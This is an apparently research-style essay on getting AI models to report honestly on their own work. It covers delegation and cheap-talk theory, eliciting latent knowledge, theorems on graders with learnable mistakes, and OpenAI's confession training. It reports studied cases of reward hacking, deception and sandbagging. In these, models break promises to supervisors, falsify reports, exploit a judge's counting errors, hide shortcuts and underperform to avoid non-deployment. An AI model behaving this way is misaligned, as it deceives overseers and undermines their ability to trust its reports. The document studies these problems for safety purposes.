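*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) sets out the conditions for Frankel's results. The exact result applies to squared losses, a constant bias, and facts drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Without normal distributions, suitable caps still approach the first best, the result the principal would get with full information, as the number of decisions grows. The facts must still be independent, and there must be a limit on how much they can vary.

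### A biased adviser can still rank

These schemes require the developer to commit in advance to the list, budget or cap. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) drops that requirement. In its model, an adviser sends a message that nobody can verify and that doesn't itself affect the adviser's payoff, and the listener then does whatever seems best. A professor who wants every student to get a job can't credibly call them all excellent. But a ranking can be credible, because the professor can't move one student up without moving another down.

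In a standard example, the facts are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the adviser always wants an action higher than the listener's ideal by a fixed amount, called the bias. If the bias exceeds 1/4, the adviser can't credibly convey anything about a single issue. With two or more issues that are alike, however, ranking them honestly is an equilibrium no matter how large the bias. Issues are alike if the adviser has the same preferences on each and the listener has no prior reason to expect one to score higher than another.

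The result still holds when the issues differ slightly, but the larger the bias, the smaller the difference can be. With two issues and a bias of 1/2, Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that an informative comparison is possible as long as neither issue matters three times as much to the adviser as the other. With a bias of 1, the ratio has to stay below 5/3. A developer with a heavily slanted model should therefore be wary of comparing a trivial script with a payment system.

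Grouping similar tasks can help. A professor known to favour one field can still credibly rank the students within each field. A developer could likewise ask for a separate ranking within each group of tasks that have similar stakes, and use audits to put the groups on a common scale.

### Correlated slants and correlated facts

Neither argument for honest ranking needs independent tasks. Frankel's swap works for any set of severities. Chakraborty and Harbaugh require only that relabelling the issues would not change the probabilities, which allows the facts to be correlated. Independence matters when the developer wants to infer a task's severity from its rank. If severities are independent draws from a known distribution, the severity of the task ranked 900th out of 1,000 is almost certainly close to the 90th percentile. If the severities share a common component, the developer can no longer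 infer a task's severity from its rank.

In an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, an analyst ranks stocks. Each stock's value combines the state of the market with something particular to the company. With enough stocks, the ranking reveals everything particular to the companies but not the state of the market. A ranking of 1,000 coding tasks would similarly reveal which ones the model handled worst, but not whether it takes more serious shortcuts than the developer expected.

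The same thing happens with a budget. Suppose training produces a worse model, whose five shortcuts are each 3 points more severe: 4, 6, 7, 10 and 12. They warrant 39 hours of review, but the budget is still 25, so the model takes 2.8 hours off each. The allocation is again 1.2, 3.2, 4.2, 7.2 and 9.2, so the developer can't tell from it that the work is worse.

Under a budget, the error on every task is the gap between the average severity that the developer planned for and the actual average. If the planned figure equals the long-run average, the expected squared error is therefore the variance of the average severity over n tasks. If r is the correlation between the severities of any two tasks, this is

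variance of one severity × (1 + (n − 1) r) / n

The formula has the same form as the one for pooled reports, but with r, which describes what happened on the tasks, in place of rho, which describes the errors in the reports. The model's constant slant does not appear in the formula, because fixing the total removes the slant's effect.

If r is zero, the error shrinks towards zero as tasks accumulate, but if r is 0.1, a tenth of the original variance remains however many tasks there are. The budget still achieves about 90% of the possible gain, so a developer who only wants to divide up review hours loses fairly little. A developer who wants to know the total learns nothing about it at any value of r, because the scheme fixed it before the model reported. Rankings and budgets thus tolerate a shared slant, but only by giving up the pooled figure that averaging was supposed to provide.

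When r is 1, every task is equally severe and there is nothing to rank. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, use this kind of case to prove that linking decisions can bring no benefit. In their model, the principal knows what the agent wants but not how the facts are distributed or related, and judges each scheme by its worst case. If the conflict of interest takes the same form on every decision, no linked scheme guarantees more than handling each decision separately. As with the pessimistic result of de Oliveira and colleagues, a developer can usually rule out the worst case, because anyone who has read a few logs knows that some shortcuts are worse than others.

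Auditing one task can supply the missing level. If the developer checks the task that got 4.2 hours and finds that it deserved 7, the developer can add 2.8 hours to the other four tasks too. This works only if the same adjustment fits every task, so its usefulness in practice depends on how uniform a real model's slant is.

### Is a learned slant uniform enough?

The closest measurements compare a model's estimate of how likely it is to succeed with its actual success rate. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for this estimate before each attempt on two benchmarks of command-line tasks. It reports that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one and 15 on the other, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. The slant differed greatly between models but hardly changed between benchmarks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also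 found overconfidence in every model it tested across 1,140 Python tasks. These results are averages over whole benchmarks, so they could hide large differences between tasks.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, all now superseded, and found that the slant changed with difficulty, from overconfidence on hard questions to underconfidence on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, then gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

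The researchers also measured how much overconfidence rose with each unit of difficulty. Accuracy on this test fell almost one for one with difficulty, so a slope of 1 means that a model was equally confident on easy and hard questions. Any slope below 1 preserves the order of questions by difficulty on average, just as it does for understated severities. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models. For Claude Haiku 3 it was 0.996, so almost none of the order could be recovered from its confidence. The test was favourable to ranking because the models could judge much of the difficulty from the question itself.

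Coding agents did much worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked a fresh copy of each model to estimate the chance that its patch was correct. The average estimates ranged from 61% to 77%, while actual success rates ranged from 22% to 35%. A successful patch got a higher estimate than a failed one only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking before the attempt, or telling the reviewer to look for bugs, raised the best figure to 64%. With only 100 tasks, these percentages are imprecise, but they suggest removing the shared slant would still leave a poor ranking.

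For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction to look for bugs lowered the estimates by about the same amount on successful and failed patches. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 by adjusting the original estimates to match the known outcomes. But such an adjustment can't change the order of the estimates, so the developer would know roughly how many patches had failed and still have little idea which ones. A further problem for Gemini 3 Pro was that its estimates before the attempt averaged 99%, which left them almost no room to differ, much like severities that have reached the bottom of the scale.

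Asking models for comparisons directly may produce better rankings. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) asked models which of two questions they were more confident about, then converted the answers into scores with methods such as the Elo chess rating system. On multiple-choice questions, these scores were better calibrated than the models' direct ratings of their confidence.

All of this evidence concerns mistaken beliefs about success. A slant learned from reward could be less uniform, because it would depend on what the reward penalised. The model that reports other shortcuts but never special-case fixes has a slant that varies with the kind of shortcut. If it sincerely sees those fixes as legitimate but slightly doubtful, a ranking may place them just below the shortcuts it reports, where a developer could find them. If it has learned to hide them, it will rank them alongside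 the clean tasks. Redwood Research saw the most overselling on work that was hard to check, which also suggests the slant varies between tasks.

When the bias differs from case to case and only the agent knows it, ranking and budgets lose most of their value. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2019) considers a manager who favours some job applicants for personal reasons. If the firm has a fixed number of places and no other information about the applicants, it can essentially only let the manager choose freely or pick at random. If it also has test results, it can let the manager choose freely as long as those hired have a high enough average score. Under normal distributions, this is the best rule when the firm knows how biased and how well informed the manager is, and the required average rises with the manager's bias. A developer could similarly run an automated detector over every log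 and let the model choose which tasks to exempt from review, as long as the exempt tasks had a low enough average suspicion score. However, the model could influence these scores because it produces the work being scored, while the manager can't alter the applicants' test results.

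## Graders whose mistakes can be predicted

A slant in a model's reports may begin with the grader, which scores some reports wrongly. Averaging over many tasks does not make these mistakes harmless if the model can predict them. The hope that it will rests on the averaging argument, applied to the grader's errors instead of the model's: if the grader is usually right, its occasional mistakes should cancel over thousands of tasks, and honesty should earn more reward than dishonesty.

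### A grader who is wrong on one task in five

Suppose the grader reads the work on each of 1,000 coding tasks and decides whether the model took a shortcut. The model, which knows what it did, answers the same question. It earns one point if its answer matches the grader's verdict and zero otherwise. The grader is wrong on 200 tasks.

If those mistakes are random, an honest answer earns 0.8 points on average and the opposite answer earns 0.2. The model can't do better than answering honestly because it can't predict which verdicts will be wrong. Compared with a perfect grader, random mistakes reduce honesty's advantage from 1 point per task to 0.6. Training may take longer, but it still favours honest answers.

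Now suppose that all 200 mistakes fall on tasks the model can recognise, such as those in a programming language that the grader reads badly. An honest model still averages 0.8 points, but a model that always says what the grader believes averages 1.0. Adding tasks only makes it more certain that the dishonest model will score higher.

Most real graders probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The table shows the points available over 1,000 tasks when the grader makes 200 mistakes.

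| Where the mistakes fall | Honest answers | Best possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 800 | 800 |
| On 40% of a recognisable 500 tasks | 800 | 800 |
| On 80% of a recognisable 250 tasks | 800 | 950 |
| On all of a recognisable 200 tasks | 800 | 1,000 |

In the second row, the model can identify the tasks on which the grader is unreliable, but this doesn't help it, because the grader is still right more often than not on those tasks. Dishonesty helps the model only if it can find tasks on which the grader is more likely to be wrong than right.

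A grader can fail this test despite a low error rate. Suppose the model took shortcuts on 200 of the 1,000 tasks, and the grader misses 60% of them at random but never flags clean work. The grader is right on 88% of tasks, yet an honest model earns 880 points and a model that denies every shortcut earns 920. The model can't predict which shortcuts the grader will miss, but it can identify the tasks where it took one, and on those tasks a denial is more likely to earn the point.

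The unreported special-case fixes could also have started this way. If the grader never recognises such a fix as a shortcut, and 150 of the model's 200 shortcuts are special-case fixes, honesty earns 850 points and agreeing with the grader earns 1,000. A model that learns to agree will answer yes on 50 tasks per thousand instead of 200, which gives its reports a shared error of −0.15. More generally, a model that copies its grader perfectly makes the same errors, so its pooled figure is the one the grader would have produced. The developer gets the grader's judgement at lower cost but learns nothing that only the model knew.

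### Two policies with the same reward

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is how to train an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced it with an imaginary vault. An AI guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow, and it can predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond but leave a fake in its place or tamper with the camera, so the picture looks the same as if the diamond were safe. An AI that predicts the picture correctly in those cases must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a component called the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and train it on cases simple enough for people to label.

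The reporter could learn either of two policies. A direct translator puts what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. On cases that people label correctly, the two give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ when the AI does something that people would misunderstand, which is when the developers most need the reporter.

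Christiano and colleagues argue that if the human labeller ever makes a mistake, training favours the simulator, which copies the mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains this with a list of answers marked right or wrong. If one mark is wrong, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the whole list, but the rule "tell the questioner what they believe" still does. The argument only works for mistakes that follow from how the labeller thinks, because a simulator of that reasoning won't predict a random slip, such as hitting the wrong key, any better than a translator will.

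Better labels help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result using inside knowledge. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer thinks of three others, checks those and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will contradict the operator's label. A reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, will match the label but would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands. Christiano and colleagues find a similar gap when they suppose that AI assistants extend human understanding, because training may give the vault's AI knowledge more easily than any assistant could explain it.

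Each of these improvements is still useful to a practical developer because it leaves fewer tasks on which the simulator would go wrong. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects them because it seeks a method that works in the worst case. It also considers favouring whichever reporter is simpler, which would help if translating were easier than simulating a person. But translating could be more complicated if the AI represents the diamond as an enormous number of atoms.

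One of their ideas does use many reports together. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the AI intervenes. The AI's plan has a feature that looks harmless to people but often leads to camera tampering. When the feature is present, the AI predicts a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of really stopping the thief, so the camera will show a safe diamond about half the time. A person who doesn't know what the feature does would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations for that picture. Over many such cases, a human simulator puts the chance of each at about 25%, and almost never reports both. A direct translator gives 49% for tampering and 1% for a successful defence, and treats the two events as unrelated.

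The negative correlation between the simulator's answers could thus expose it, even though no single answer would. Averaging the reports would discard this correlation. Christiano and colleagues warn that if training penalised the correlation, a simulator could learn to adjust its answers to hide it. The test may therefore be more useful for examining a finished model than for training one.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, ran a contest for better ideas. According to Astral Codex Ten, the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes worth $274,000 in total, but it didn't find a complete solution. In April 2022 Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, put the chance of solving the whole problem at perhaps one in three.

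### When a mistake is learnable

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved theorems about the choice between these policies. They describe the model's situation with a causal influence diagram, a chart of variables that uses arrows to show what affects what and marks the model's decisions and its reward. One of the variables is the grader, which forms its best guess about the answer from whatever it can observe. The model earns 1 for matching that guess and 0 otherwise.

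The grader makes a learnable mistake if, for some question under some conditions that occur in training,

most likely verdict, given what the model sees ≠ most likely truth, given what the model sees

This generalizes the 50% test. In the table above, the mistakes in the last two rows are learnable and those in the first two are not. The grader that misses 60% of shortcuts also makes learnable mistakes, because whenever the model knows it took a shortcut, the most likely verdict is "clean".

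Their Theorem 5.1 states that if the grader makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. An agent is robustly capable if it earns as much reward as possible under every set of conditions considered. In the proof, reward depends only on matching the grader's verdict, so such an agent always gives the most likely verdict. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent this capable must have an accurate model of its environment, so it also knows the most likely truth. Where the mistake is learnable, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, so the agent says something it doesn't believe.

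The problem therefore gets worse as models become more capable. A weak model may stay honest because it hasn't learned what the grader misses, but a more capable model is more likely to learn this. This undermines the hope that more capable models can be graded less accurately.

However, Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest only if every answer it would give is honest, so a single learnable mistake is enough for the theorem to apply. If the grader has a predictable blind spot on one task in 1,000, the best policy gives one dishonest answer and 999 honest ones. The shared error is then at most 0.001, which few developers would notice. If the blind spot covers 150 tasks, the theorem's conclusion is the same but the shared error is 150 times larger. The theorem doesn't address how many tasks have learnable mistakes or the direction of those mistakes, and the developer needs to know both.

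### Flawless feedback leaves a tie

A developer might respond by training only on tasks that the grader always gets right. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes on the training set, but some adversarial programs outside it have failures too subtle for the engineer to find. One model learns to report whether code is correct, and another learns to report what the engineer would conclude. Both earn full reward throughout training. When given a program with a hidden failure, the first model reports the failure and the second calls the code correct.

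Theorem 5.2 generalises this. Suppose the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know it could produce any of them, it may produce one that simulates the grader instead of an honest one. Adding a million more tasks of the same kind would not make the method favour either agent, because both answer all of them identically.

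The theorem shows that a training method that judges a model only by its behaviour cannot guarantee an honest model, but it doesn't show how likely a dishonest one is. It is compatible with 99 training runs in 100 producing an honest model. Real training methods also tend to favour some solutions over others, and a developer who understood those tendencies well enough to rule out the simulator would no longer be using an indifferent method. Neither would a developer who could read the model's beliefs from its internal workings and train on those.

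### What the theorems leave out

The proofs assume that the model and its developers represent the world with the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for both. They also assume that the model never misperceives what it observes, and that each question is about the value of one variable. Finally, they assume that the grader understands the world correctly and is wrong only because it can't observe everything. Friedl and colleagues call this last assumption too optimistic. Real graders also reason badly, which gives a model more mistakes to learn.

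Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the model's answer affects only its reward, so the answer can't change the grader's mind. But a model can support an admission with evidence. A grader who would have missed a special-case fix may recognise it once the model points to the line of code. The chance that the grader misses a shortcut then depends on what the model says. If this chance is 60% after a denial but only 5% after a detailed admission, an admission earns 0.95 points and a denial 0.6, so honesty earns more reward. This helps only when the evidence is easy to follow. An admission might not convince the grader if even an expert would struggle to understand the fault.

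The theorems also don't describe what training does to any actual model, because real models aren't robustly capable and training can stop well before a model finds the policy with the highest reward. They do show why incentives alone are an incomplete solution. Quotas and rankings come from mechanism design, which takes an agent's preferences as given and sets the consequences of each report. Friedl and colleagues stress that eliciting latent knowledge is different, because the developers want training to produce a model that answers honestly even when an answer has no consequences for it. For example, a user who asks a finished model whether it took a shortcut usually can't reward its answer.

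### Noise, bias and uncertainty about the grader

An online discussion in 2026 considered how much these arguments matter for language models. It followed a post by OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), about rewarding models for confessing misconduct. One commenter doubted that a few wrong labels could ruin a model's honesty. Human raters often work with poor instructions and too little time, yet the models that learn from them do well on many tasks. The commenter suggested that a language model already contains many possible characters, including an honest one, and that training mostly strengthens some of them relative to others. On this view, if the honest character earns more reward overall, occasional reward for a deceptive one shouldn't matter.

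Another commenter replied that this confuses noise with bias. Language models tolerate random errors in their training signal but learn consistent ones. As an example, the commenter cited evidence that models give more sympathetic relationship advice when a message mentions a boyfriend than when it mentions a girlfriend. An answer that simulates the grader earns reward whenever a truthful answer does, and also on some tasks where the truthful answer doesn't. Training can therefore produce the honest character only if that character starts with a large enough advantage.

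A toy calculation shows how long such an advantage might last. Suppose honesty starts with 1,000 times the weight of simulation, and each point of reward multiplies a policy's weight by 1.01. If the grader is wrong on a fifth of tasks, and the model can recognise which ones, simulation earns 200 more points per thousand tasks and honesty loses its lead after about 3,500 tasks. If the grader is wrong on a recognisable 1%, the lead lasts for about 70,000 tasks. If the mistakes are random, the lead never disappears. Unlike this calculation, real training can reinforce only answers that the model tries, which favours the first commenter's view. If simulation starts rare enough, training may end before the model has tried it often enough to learn that it earns more reward.

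A third contributor argued that a developer can make it hard for a model to simulate its grader. If the scenarios vary and the model doesn't know exactly how people will evaluate it, simulating the grader requires guesses, some of which will be wrong. An honest model doesn't need to make these guesses. On this view, the eliciting-latent-knowledge problem looks so bad partly because its examples give the AI perfect knowledge of the grader.

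This works against a model that simulates its grader on every task. If the model mispredicts the grader's verdict on more than 20% of tasks, it gets less reward than an honest model whose grader is wrong on 20%. But a model could also answer honestly by default and answer dishonestly only when it is confident the grader will be wrong. To discourage that policy too, the developer has to keep the model's estimate of the grader's error rate below 50% on every kind of task the model can recognise.

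Using several graders can make their mistakes unpredictable to the model. Suppose the developer has five graders, each wrong on a recognisable fifth of the tasks, and picks one at random to score each report. If their blind spots don't overlap, exactly one of the five is wrong about any given task. The model may know every blind spot, but it can't tell which grader will score its report, so on each task it faces a 20% chance that the grader is wrong and does best by being honest.

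If all five graders share the same blind spot, picking one at random changes nothing. If three share a blind spot and the other two have separate ones, a randomly picked grader has a 60% chance of error on the fifth of tasks in the shared blind spot. The best policy then earns 840 points per thousand tasks, against 800 for honesty, so the incentive to deceive is smaller but still there. The averaging argument therefore requires the graders' errors to be independent too. Kohli's nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones, so a developer probably shouldn't expect much independence from AI graders. Human experts, programs that run tests and AI judges may share fewer blind spots with one another.

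The developer can also move the 50% threshold by changing the rewards. Suppose the model loses 9 points, instead of earning nothing, when the grader rejects a denial. If the model took a shortcut, it now does better to deny it only if it thinks the grader is more than 91% likely to miss it. This would make the model honest again under the grader that misses 60% of shortcuts. But on clean work, the model does better to confess to a shortcut it didn't take if it thinks the grader is more than about 9% likely to wrongly flag one. A heavy penalty for rejected denials is therefore best suited to a grader that misses real shortcuts but rarely flags ones that didn't happen.

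### Measuring how closely a model follows its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested whether models adjust their behaviour to the grader. They call this tendency reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader, ignored the user's request and answered 4.

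Such examples show that reward-seeking occurs, but prompts are a poor way to measure it. A model may not believe what it reads about a grader, or it may recognise the prompt as a test and change its behaviour. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of articles, memos and other documents they had generated, which treated a false claim about the grader as fact.

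Changing only the belief about the grader would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, the model may simply have inferred that users like it too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted style f and the other authority wanted its opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. Their measure is

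grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the other authority wants f

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, and one that follows the other authority has a negative gap.

To validate the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority for all three on short Python tasks. But the team's full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, which may explain the failure. A small gap is therefore weak evidence about which authority a model follows.

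The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers tested each checkpoint on 14 sets of tasks, measuring its preference in three choices between two coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks. The average gap in favour of the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority the researchers set against it. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* considers other explanations, including that later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, and finds none that accounts for the trend.

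The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it couldn't finish the task without it. The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When it believed the reverse, it broke its promise in 9%. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

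The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before the researchers changed its beliefs. Telling it that the grader wanted completion did little to make it less honest, while telling it that the grader wanted honesty made a large difference. This could mean that it already expected graders to reward completion. It also means that a model could do extremely well on an honesty test while keeping its promises only because it thinks the grader wants it to.

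Learning to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had separately trained two models to exploit flaws in how they were scored. In one coding-style test, this training raised gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap from 33 percentage points to 86. Kimi K2.5's gap rose only from 2 to 15, which Højmark and colleagues say matches Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

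The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how the finished o3 behaved, and newer models have long since replaced o3. The results also come mainly from coding tasks, where models get a lot of reward training and the signs of grading are often obvious. A model might follow its grader on coding tasks but mostly disregard it in ordinary conversation.

### One belief acting on many tasks

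A model's belief about its grader is a plausible source of shared error because the model brings that belief to every task. In the promise-breaking test, changing what the late checkpoint believed about one grader changed how often it broke its promises, so its false promises were not unrelated errors. The same change also affected whether it falsified regulatory reports in a different test.

The promise-breaking rates show roughly how strong this common cause can be. Suppose training were equally likely to leave a model with either belief, each run were a separate task, and each broken promise were an error. For the late checkpoint, the error rate would be either 87% or 9%, depending on the belief. The variance between those rates is 0.15, out of a total of 0.25 for a single run, so rho is about 0.6. Any number of tasks would then be worth fewer than two independent ones. For the early checkpoint,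 with rates of 40% and 24%, rho is about 0.03, and an unlimited number of tasks would be worth about 34 independent ones.

These figures are higher than the correlation a developer should expect, because the researchers deliberately planted opposite beliefs and all the runs came from one kind of scenario. Separate runs of the same training process would probably produce models with similar beliefs about the grader. That would lower rho, because every model would have much the same slant, but it wouldn't make the reports accurate. The developer would still need to learn the size of the slant from a source other than the grader, such as random checks against the truth.

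The model could also believe different things about different graders. If it learns that one grader overlooks special-case fixes and another overlooks missing tests, its reports will slant differently on the tasks it associates with each. Tasks associated with the same grader then share errors, and averaging helps if there are many such groups that slant in different directions. It helps much less if the model has learned something true of nearly all its graders, for instance that they give more credit to work that sounds finished.

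## Training models to confess

Confession training, which OpenAI introduced in December 2025, rewards a model for admitting what it did wrong, on the assumption that a grader can check an admission more easily than a denial. It is the best-developed practical method for getting a model to report on itself, but both the argument for it and its main result depend on averages.

### A second output with its own reward

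The model answers the user as usual. A further message then asks for a confession, a report on how well the answer followed the instructions. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the report lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model, the judge, scores the report for completeness and accuracy.

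That score never affects the reward for the answer. If the model fooled the grader of its answer, it keeps that reward and earns more by honestly admitting what it did. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect the reward and keep what they took. In the quota examples, the model had a reason to deny its shortcuts because it lost points for every flagged task, a penalty that confession training removes.

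The judge does not need to be given the truth, so OpenAI can request confessions on any training task instead of building special tests with known answers. Barak and colleagues hope to scale up confession training along with the rest of a model's training. But without the truth, the judge is another fallible grader, and the model could learn the judge's mistakes.

The answer and the confession are rewarded separately, but the same network writes both, so training on one can still change the other.

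### When an honest confession pays

Barak and colleagues accept that a model could fool the judge of its confessions too. They argue that it usually won't be worth the trouble. Take a coding task that the model has a 10% chance of solving properly and a 50% chance of passing by a trick. The trick earns more reward on average, so training favours it. The confession that follows involves a different comparison. Even if a denial would fool the judge half the time, the model earns more by confessing, provided that

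chance the judge accepts an honest confession > chance the judge accepts a denial

They give two reasons to expect this. A model that cheated on purpose can easily produce the evidence, and it is easier for the judge to verify one stated fault than to search for every possible one. Both reasons are stronger when the cheating is more blatant.

The comparison is sound for a single task but can mislead when a developer applies it to average rates. Suppose the model has broken an instruction on each of 1,000 tasks. The judge accepts a denial 10% of the time on half of them and 90% of the time on the other half, for an average of 50%. It accepts an honest confession 70% of the time on all tasks. The table shows how many points each policy earns if an accepted report is worth one point.

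| Policy | Denials succeed 10% of the time (500 tasks) | Denials succeed 90% of the time (500 tasks) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deny | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Always confess | 350 | 350 | 700 |
| Confess only on the first group | 350 | 450 | 800 |

On average, honest confessions beat denials 70% to 50%. Yet the policy with the highest reward hides 500 of the 1,000 violations. Adding more tasks from the two groups would still leave half of the violations hidden.

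The model has to tell the groups apart, though not perfectly. If its guess about a task's group is right with probability q, a denial on a task it assigns to the second group succeeds with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), which exceeds 0.7 when q is above 0.75. The developer therefore needs honest confessions to beat denials on every kind of task the model can recognise. The same condition applies to any grader whose mistakes the model can learn to predict.

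The gap is likely to be widest where the misconduct is subtle. In an online discussion of confession training, one critic imagined tampering that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains the tampering, there is a 5% chance that the judge will misunderstand and mark the report as inaccurate. A denial would then be marked accurate 99.9% of the time, and an honest confession 95% of the time. The critic also pointed out that a model can admit to only a few minor faults, and the report will look complete if the judge doesn't notice the tampering.

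The critic suggested a bonus for the worst fault the model accurately confesses. If the judge understands an explanation only one time in five, and a denial almost always succeeds, the bonus would have to exceed four times the ordinary reward. But with a bonus of that size, a model that had done clean work would earn more on average by inventing a serious fault than by reporting honestly, if the judge believed the invention more than about one time in five. One of the scheme's developers replied that OpenAI was exploring ways to give the judge more computing power than the model it judges, and was penalising omissions heavily. The developer added that a model can report a difficult judgement call without knowing the right answer, which makes such admissions easier to train.

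### Whether training finds the selective policy

Training may not produce the policy in the last row of the table. Bottman and Oblomkov experimented with small models that had a similar choice between a claim that was always rewarded and one that was rewarded only with proof. They found that an update on one prompt also shifted the model's verdicts on others. In a model trained on logic puzzles, an update on one type of puzzle shifted verdicts on the other type about as much as it shifted verdicts on puzzles of the same type.

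If confession training worked the same way, this sharing would at first favour honesty. Confessing beats denying by 0.6 points on the first group of tasks, while denying beats confessing by only 0.2 on the second, so updates that moved every task together would push the model towards confessing everywhere. But in Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis, a prompt stops affecting the updates once the model gives the same verdict on it every time. After the model had learned to confess consistently on the first group, only the second group would still affect the updates. If the model could tell the groups apart and still occasionally denied on the second, it could gradually learn to deny there. A short training run might therefore produce a more honest model than a long one.

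Their results also suggest a risk in rewarding admissions too heavily. When the reward for a proven bug was three times the break-even level, two code models started calling correct programs buggy. By the end of training they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74%. At twice the break-even level, the figures were about the same as before training. A large reward for confessing to serious faults could similarly lead a model to report faults in work that has none.

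One of the OpenAI developers hopes that honesty in confessions could become a reflex that the model follows without working out what it can get away with. A model with this reflex would not look for tasks where denial would be rewarded. Whether the model kept the reflex would then depend on how often training rewarded dishonest confessions.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, since superseded, to confess. It then tested the model on datasets that differed from the training tasks and were designed to provoke scheming, hacking, instruction violations and made-up facts. On average across these evaluations, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

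The 4.4% figure is the share of all cases in which the model misbehaved and did not confess, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it confessed. If the model misbehaved in half of the cases, it hid about 9% of its misconduct, but if it misbehaved in a tenth of them, it hid 44%. The figure is also an average over evaluations, so confessions could work badly on one evaluation even though the average is low. Barak and colleagues report considerable variation between evaluations.

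A more direct test of the threshold argument used a judge that the researchers knew to be weak. The main model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge graded both the answers and the confessions, and it was poor at counting. The main model learned to exploit this, for example by writing "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule, but confessions improved until the model admitted nearly every failure.

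This is good evidence that a weak judge can be enough when a confession is easy to check. A judge that struggles to count every sentence in a letter may still be able to check one sentence that the model points to. But the test covered only one concrete kind of cheating, where the condition for honesty probably held on almost every task, so it doesn't show what happens when the judge can't verify the confession either.

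In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. A separate model sorted each one by whether it

- named the misbehaviour as the reason an instruction had not been followed,
- mentioned the misbehaviour elsewhere,
- was unsure whether it had happened,
- left it out, or
- denied it.

Training produced many more confessions of the first kind when the model had misbehaved, and fewer that expressed only uncertainty. It made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the model had seldom accused itself falsely before training.

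Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, was the exception. In this evaluation the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and training appeared to make its confessions worse. Barak and colleagues read the failures and found that most were borderline, because the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold. That omission is still serious, because a developer reading the confession might not be able to tell whether the model was hiding an ability or lacked it.

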